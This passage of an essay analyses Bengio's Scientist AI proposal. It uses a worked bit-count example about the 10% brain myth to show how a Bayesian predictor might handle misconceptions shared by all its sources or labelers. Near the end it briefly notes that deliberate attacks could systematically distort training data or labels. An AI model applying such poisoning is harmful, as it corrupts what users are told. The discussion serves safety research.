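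The model is trained to match the probability that Bayes' rule gives after taking all the records into account. Bayes' rule needs a starting probability for each possible explanation, and Bengio and colleagues suggest giving shorter explanations a higher one. Description length therefore matters here too, but it now applies to explanations of why people wrote what they did.

Earlier experiments showed that ordinary models also infer things about their sources, but we can only ask them what text comes next. Scientist AI would have a separate format for asking whether a claim is true. It could answer that many people would say we use 10% of our brains, and also that the claim is false.

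### A myth with a thousand authors

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that ordinary models would start to call the Earth flat if their training text repeated that claim often enough. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio accepted this and said that the evidence is clearer for biases that most people share. He argued that his system would resist these biases better because it could explain a popular false belief by the psychology and culture of the people who hold it.

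How would that work for the 10% myth? Suppose that 1,000 authors state it, and that the data also include brain scans that show activity throughout the brain. The myth is either true or false, and the authors either reached it independently or picked up a popular saying. That makes four explanations, and one can compare how many bits each needs to account for the data. The numbers here are invented:

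- Adding a popular saying to the explanation costs 20 bits.
- Independent authors make the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Authors who know the saying make it 90% of the time either way.
- Independent authors choose among eight equally common wordings, which costs 3 bits each. Authors who repeat a saying mostly use the same words, which costs 1 bit each.
- The scans cost 10 bits more to explain if the myth is true.

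| Explanation | Saying | Claims | Wording | Scans | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, reached independently | 0 | 152 | 3,000 | 10 | 3,162 |
| False, reached independently | 0 | 3,322 | 3,000 | 0 | 6,322 |
| True, popular saying | 20 | 152 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,182 |
| False, popular saying | 20 | 152 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,172 |

The shortest explanation is that the myth is false and the authors are repeating a saying. Each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, and this one is about 10 bits shorter than the next shortest, so it is about 1,000 times as likely. The number of authors doesn't affect the choice between the two, just as witnesses who copy one another add no evidence.

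The result depends on both clues. Without the scans, the last two explanations tie and the predictor gives the myth a probability of 50%. Without the differences in wording, the totals are 162, 3,322, 182 and 172 bits, and the predictor gives the myth a probability of about 99.9%. Stronger measurements could make up for the missing differences in wording. If the myth made the scans 30 bits harder to explain instead of 10, the predictor would give it a low probability.

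The predictor also needs the Explainer to suggest the popular saying. The rule about suggestions guarantees only that the predictor considers whether the myth is true. If the Explainer suggests nothing else, only the first two rows remain, and the myth is favored by more than 3,000 bits, which no realistic set of brain scans would overcome. The records would therefore have to preserve signs of a common origin, such as dates, citations and exact wording, and the Explainer would have to learn to use them.

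### What the proposal assumes

Bengio and colleagues make no separate assumption about errors that all sources share. They do assume that, as the data grows, it will eventually show everything observations can show about how the world works, and that nobody has selected it to mislead the system. They also expect facts to explain most of what people say. A myth can fit this expectation, since the existence of a popular saying is itself a fact about the world.

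But if every source makes the same mistake and no measurement contradicts it, the best explanation of the data may be that the mistaken claim is true. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports the probability that the data support, and they acknowledge that this probability can be wrong when the data are insufficient. They also argue that, with enough computation, the predictor will rarely give a confident answer when the ideal Bayesian calculation gives an uncertain one. That doesn't help when the ideal calculation gives a confident but wrong answer, as in the example without the wording clue.

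Another concern is the supply of verified facts, since proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements cover little of history, politics or what people want. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) acknowledged that these facts would provide little training data for the factual form of statement. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) He answered that the predictor would get practice on every subject because it has to estimate whether each recorded claim is true.

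Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system needs verified facts, mainly to learn how to state a fact as opposed to a claim. People could then use the same form to ask about psychology or politics. Wiblin could imagine this either working well on such subjects or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the predictor would fail by being unsure, which is desirable when safety is at stake. That is plausible when evidence is merely scarce, but if there is plenty of evidence and all of it comes from people who share a mistake, the predictor could be confidently wrong.

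When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the unobserved statements drifts during training. For shared errors, the worst case would be that "X is true" comes to mean "people generally say X". Bengio and colleagues argue that a statement with a distorted meaning would fit poorly with the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims it has to explain, so the correct meaning should compress the data better. This argument is weakest for a myth that nearly everyone repeats and few people have measured, because the two meanings then fit almost the same records.

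They propose to test for such drift by asking about the same claim in both forms. Well-known misconceptions would suit this test, because a predictor that still distinguishes the two meanings should rate them as common but false.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

Shared errors could also enter through the labels. A person or program has to decide which records are factual observations, and the predictor treats those as certain. Wiblin raised this with Bengio, who was sure that a small percentage of wrong labels would make little difference. His view is reasonable for scattered mistakes, but a misconception shared by the people or models doing the labeling would produce the same wrong label every time.

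Wiblin sketched a quick first version in which language models would pick out the verified facts, keeping to statements that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio said the plan was to build such a rough version, but he didn't discuss the 99.9% criterion. Like a filter that looks for disagreement, that criterion would accept any misconception that almost everyone held.

The written proposal is stricter, since it limits facts to measurements, computations and proofs. Yet one of its examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which astronomers inferred from measurements. A medieval scholar who followed that example would have labeled "The Sun orbits the Earth" a fact, and the system would then have had to interpret all later evidence to fit it. Recording only the observed positions of the planets would have left both theories open.

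Deliberate attacks raise a similar problem. A planted document counts only as evidence that some source made a claim, which should limit the damage. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out attacks that systematically distort the training data or the labeling.

The proposal specifies what the labeling must achieve but doesn't include a finished method. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, for a first test, LawZero could train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. A cheaper option is to train an existing model further on the relabeled data, but that gives up the mathematical guarantees, and the model may already have absorbed the misconceptions in its original training text.

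Krestnikov's algebra problems would allow a more direct test of shared error. Researchers could label each solution as some author's claim, have most authors follow the same false rule, and add a few computer-checked answers labeled as verified facts. They could then measure how many checked answers the predictor needs before it rejects the false rule on new problems, and whether that number rises as more authors repeat the error.
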